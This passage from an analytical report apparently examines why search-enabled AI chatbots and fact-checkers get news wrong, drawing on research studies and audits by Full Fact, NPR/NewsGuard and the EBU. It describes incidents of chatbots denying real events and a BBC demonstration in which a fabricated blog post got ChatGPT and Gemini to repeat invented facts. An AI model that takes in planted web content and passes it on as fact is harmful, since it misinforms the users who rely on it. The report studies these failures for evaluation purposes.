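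The labelling rule also raises the share of errors attributed to retrieval, because Jiao and colleagues label only the earliest error in each case. If a search misses a page that the model would have misread anyway, they label only the search error, whereas TREKTrace could give the case two labels.

Other work suggests that irrelevant text does little to reduce the accuracy of reasoning models. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, gave models 18 documents, two of which contained the answer. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.5 percent with those two documents alone and averaged 23.3 percent with all 18. When Qwen3-8B reasoned step by step, it scored about the same with all 18 documents as with the two alone.

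The added documents were not designed to offer competing answers. For example, a question about the county where an American racing driver was born came with an article on the Minsk Region of Belarus. A model can simply ignore that article, whereas it must decide which source to believe when one page names China and another names India. Even so, Qwen3-8B overlooked some evidence. Its accuracy on the Wikipedia questions rose by 2.6 to 5.4 points when Zhang and colleagues told it which two documents to use.

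The table sets these conditions side by side.

| Study | Facts | Evidence available | Models | Where most failures arose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, small stores | Settled facts and archived claims | Gold evidence and little else | One 9B model | Verdicts and validation rules |
| The same, full stores | The same | All of a Wikipedia snapshot, or archived web pages | The same | Cited pages that never arrived (AVeriTeC) and definite verdicts where annotators abstained (Wikipedia) |
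| Jiao and colleagues | Settled, several facts per question | Five passages per search from 2018 Wikipedia | Two 8B models | Mixed, about half from sound queries that returned too little |
| Zhang and colleagues | Settled or fictional | 18 fixed documents, always including the gold ones | Mainly 7B to 14B models | Overlooked evidence, less so with reasoning |
| Hu and colleagues | Fast-changing | The live web | GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Distraction by other pages |

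Much of the disagreement could arise even if every verifier were equally good. Let r be the chance that the evidence reaches the verifier and u the chance that the verifier then uses it correctly. If the checker always fails without the evidence, the share of failures due to missing evidence is

(1 − r) / (1 − r × u)

If a verifier uses evidence correctly 80 percent of the time and its search delivers the evidence 95 percent of the time, missing evidence accounts for 21 percent of the failures. If the search delivers the evidence only 60 percent of the time, that share rises to 77 percent. A developer would blame the verifier in the first case and the search in the second, although the verifier is the same.

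The 9B model's errors followed a similar pattern. Among its errors on claims with gold evidence, some of that evidence was missing in 2 of 62 cases with the small stores and 68 of 90 with the full ones. The comparison is inexact because the researchers traced annotators' answers in the small AVeriTeC stores but whole cited pages in the full ones.

The causes of wrong verdicts on a changed fact probably shift over time. In the first days after India passed China in population, few pages would have reflected the change, so a checker would have failed mostly for lack of evidence. Months later, current pages are easy to find but the old ones are still online, so more of the failures should come from the verifier choosing an outdated page.

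## Audits of chatbots in public use

About 10 percent of people now use AI chatbots for news, according to a Reuters Institute survey cited in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Most of these chatbots can search the web, but a search usually runs only if the model triggers one. Auditors ask the chatbots about current claims and score the answers. These audits test the whole product, including its search engine, but auditors seldom see which pages the search retrieved.

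### Before and after a fact-check

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran the audit that comes closest to testing source lag and published the results on 28 August 2026. Starting in February, its reporters wrote neutral questions about claims they were checking and put each one to ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models just before their article on the claim came out, then again afterward.

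In the first five months, Full Fact identified 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Many of the 39 cover several models, so the number of wrong answers is higher. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate. It also doesn't state whether search was on for every model, but some later answers cited its new articles, so at least some models used the web.

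If missing evidence caused an error, publishing the evidence should correct it, and in several cases the answer did change. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real answered correctly after the fact-check appeared. Grok and one Gemini model corrected errors about other claims and cited Full Fact's articles. These citations are the best evidence that the articles led to the corrections. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* similarly found that search-enabled models cited PolitiFact more than any other source.

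Some corrections could have happened without the article. Chatbots' answers to the same question often vary between runs. If a chatbot answers a question correctly 60 percent of the time, regardless of what is online, a second run would correct 60 percent of its first-run errors by chance. Asking each question several times before publication would show how large this effect is. Other news outlets may also have published corrections between the two runs.

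Most of the errors have another possible cause besides source lag. Of the 33 entries from before publication, 27 concern what a picture or video shows or whether it is genuine, and chatbots are poor at judging this. OECD's *AI Chatbots Fail to Detect AI-Generated Videos, Enabling Misinformation Spread* (2026) describes a NewsGuard test in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok failed to recognise 78 to 95 percent of AI-generated videos without watermarks. OpenAI objected that Full Fact's prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files, so some models may never have seen the picture. A fact-check gives such a model a written answer, which can correct the error even if the web was otherwise up to date.

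Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's article to answer correctly that an image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, was fake, while two other Gemini models still called it real. Search could evidently reach the article, so source lag probably doesn't explain the two failures. Those models may not have searched, may have missed the article or may have overridden it.

Only one listed error clearly involves a fact that had changed. Grok first attributed a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor of New York in January 2026. After the fact-check, it corrected the quotation but stated that Mamdani was not the mayor, which looks like outdated memory. If Grok had read an article that called Mamdani the mayor, the error would also be a case of override, but the published record doesn't show what it read.

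Google replied that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them. Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online, so the results can't show how the website would have answered before they were published.

### Chatbots, search engines and AI summaries

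Chatbots did much better in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. It covered 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading one that assumed the story was true. In mid-July 2026, they put these 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with internet access, and collected 180 answers.

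NPR checked whether each answer corrected the claim at the start, analysed the premise or its sources accurately at some point, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three was a "debunk", one that did none was a "fail", and anything else was "muddled". On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. For example, all six rejected the premise of a question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled.

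For the comparison with search engines, NPR counted a chatbot's answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the story at all. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, so one good link was enough to pass, even below several bad ones. The chatbots still had a lower failure rate than the search engines.

AI summaries, the short answers that appear above search results, debunked the stories in a majority of cases but failed more often than the search engines. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and usually debunked the story. Microsoft Bing's appeared for fewer than 15 and usually didn't debunk it, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing's result is based on a small sample, and outsiders can't easily repeat the test because Bing no longer produces a summary for the failed queries that NPR reported to Microsoft.

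The timing of the questions probably explains part of the contrast with Full Fact. NewsGuard had already written fact-checks of all 15 stories, so corrections were more likely to be online. The NPR experiment is therefore a better test of how chatbots handle contradictory sources than of source lag. Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in failed answers than in successful ones, which suggests that the sites misled it. Alternatively, the harder stories may have had fewer reliable pages to cite.

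Every story in the experiment was false, so a chatbot that rejected any surprising claim would have earned a perfect score.

### What the headline rates count

NewsGuard also runs its own regular audit, which uses harsher prompts and produces higher failure rates. In the January 2026 round of its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 percent of the time. NewsGuard tested the same 11 chatbots in May, again using ten false claims, but did not include an overall rate in its public announcement.

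The audit uses neutral prompts, leading prompts and prompts from an imagined "malign actor" who wants help spreading the claim. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the last two kinds because real users often arrive with assumptions or an agenda. That is a fair reason to include them. But a request to write propaganda is more a test of whether a chatbot will refuse than of whether it can check a fact, so the average rate mixes the two abilities.

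Refusals also complicate the trend. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims 35 percent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier. The share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero over the same period, according to a NewsGuard passage quoted in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. If every other answer corrected the claim, the share of correct answers also rose, from 51 to 65 percent. Among the prompts the chatbots answered, the error rate rose from 26 to 35 percent, a smaller increase than the near doubling in the report's title.

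The chatbots had also gained web access by then, and Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that this and fewer refusals made some answers more accurate while amplifying falsehoods in others. Because web access and refusal rates changed together, the audit can't separate their effects. Results for single products can also vary widely. Euronews (2025) reports that Perplexity's failure rate rose from zero to 46 percent in a year, and that NewsGuard's report does not explain why.

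The largest broadcaster audit is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found significant issues in 45 percent of the answers and sourcing problems in 31 percent. The EBU was still citing these figures in July 2026, so it has probably not published newer results.

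An answer can have a significant issue without stating anything false, for instance by crediting the wrong source, so failure rates depend heavily on what an audit measures. In a Forum AI study, 90 percent of four chatbots' answers to election questions failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36 percent contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

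| Audit | When tested | Number of answers | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact | From February 2026 | Not published | A major error | None given |
| NPR and NewsGuard | July 2026 | 180 | Anything short of a full debunk | About 25% |
| NewsGuard | January 2026 | 330, with three prompts per claim | Repeating the false claim | Over 28% |
| EBU | June–July 2025 | Over 3,000 | Any significant issue | 45% |

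These rates don't show which year's chatbots were better, because each audit chose different questions and counted different faults. None of the four audits reports a comparison with the same chatbots without search, so the rates also can't show how many errors search prevented or caused.

### An audit with search turned off

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,100 multiple-choice questions from 9 to 22 February 2026 about that day's BBC News articles in six languages. The models were Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o-mini. With search on, they answered 88.1 percent correctly on average, ranging from 69.0 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 95.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

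The researchers also ran the models without search on the questions from the US and Canada service, and accuracy fell by 31 to 46 points. The models still answered 51 to 61 percent correctly, well above the 20 percent expected from random guessing, because they could often infer a plausible answer from the five options. In a one-day check, accuracy dropped by about 16 points when the researchers removed the options. Most users ask open questions, so the accuracy without options is closer to what they would experience.

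Three language models then sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. The table compares their labels with the failures that recur in laboratory studies.

| Cause | Share of errors | Closest failure |
|---|---|---|
| The search found little or nothing relevant | 38.8% | May include source lag |
| The model used a related page with different details | 32.7% | Resembles contradictory sources |
| The model replaced the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 8.2% | Override |
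| The model confused dates or gave outdated information | 1.8% | Outdated page or memory |
| Other causes, such as unusable formatting | 18.4% | None |

The first category does not separate source lag from other causes. The search service may not yet have stored an article that was only hours old, but a poor query or a block on AI crawlers would produce the same result. The BBC restricts such crawlers, and Claude and GPT-4o-mini never cited its articles, though they usually found the answers elsewhere.

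The second category only resembles a contradiction, because the model may have seen just one of the two pages. In one case, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources gave 10 to 12 percent. A model that accurately reported the English sources therefore chose the wrong option. The labels are also uncertain, since all three judging models agreed on only 54.5 percent of the errors.

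In a separate test, Suzgun and colleagues changed a detail in each question so that it contained a false premise. One question credited a statistic to the Heritage Foundation when it came from another organisation. The four models tested on ordinary questions scored 88 to 96 percent, but on 100 questions with false premises, Grok 4 scored 70 percent and GPT-5 scored 19 percent. Claude flagged 78 percent of the false premises but scored only 46 percent, because it didn't always choose the right option afterwards. In an ordinary conversation, its warning might have alerted the user.

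Except for Grok 4's, these scores are well below the average of about three-quarters in NPR's experiment, which mixed neutral and leading questions. One likely reason is that the propaganda stories had circulated widely enough for fact-checkers to write about them, but nobody had published corrections of details the researchers had just altered. To notice an altered detail, a chatbot had to compare the question with an ordinary news report.

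### Denials of real events

In January 2026, hours after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about the raid, and it replied, "That didn't happen." *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) examined the error. The model's training data ended in September 2024, so it could not include the event. When the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, asked the same question two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly.

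CJR concludes that ChatGPT probably failed to search the first time. If so, none of the three failures applies, because the sources were not necessarily out of date and the model had no new evidence to weigh or override. It answered from its prior, as a checker with optional search would whenever it skipped the search. But the two tests took place on different days, and far more coverage existed by the second. Without a log of the first exchange, source lag remains possible, though it seems unlikely for an event that was major news within hours.

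Perplexity also denied the capture and suggested that reports of it probably came from misinformation. A company spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR interprets this to mean that the system used less computation for the answer. Few outsiders could have guessed this from the answer alone.

Perplexity's account on X had made a similar error the previous September. A day after a gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk, the account stated that Kirk had never been shot and was "still alive", according to The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025). The answer could have come from outdated memory or from an unreliable post or page. It is unclear from the report whether the account had searched or what it had found.

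### Repeating a false page

A chatbot that searches can also pick up a falsehood it would not have produced from memory. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) describes how a BBC journalist demonstrated this by publishing a blog post of invented facts, which ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews soon repeated. Because the facts were invented, the blog was almost certainly the source, which makes the cause clearer than in most public incidents.

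The blog incident doesn't fit any of the three failures well. Nothing in the world had changed, so source lag played no part, and a model probably had no correct belief about the invented facts to abandon. Other pages may not have contradicted the blog either. The incident shows that a single page can mislead a chatbot when nothing else covers the subject, but not how often people encounter such pages in normal use.

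In June 2026, Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* reported an error about a much better-known subject. Source lag and outdated model memory can't explain the error, because the death never happened. The model could have relied on a false or satirical page, or misread an accurate one. If the search also returned current news about Trump, the sources conflicted and the model chose the wrong one. An investigator would need the retrieved pages to confirm this.

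Researchers who run their own tests can save the pages a model retrieves, as Walters and colleagues did when they logged GPT-5.6 Luna's live searches. Without such a record, an auditor of a public chatbot can still narrow down the cause of an outdated answer by asking the same question in several new chats, half of them with an instruction to search. If the answers are right only with the instruction, the chatbot was probably skipping the search. If they are wrong either way, the auditor can check whether the cited pages contain the current fact before those pages change.
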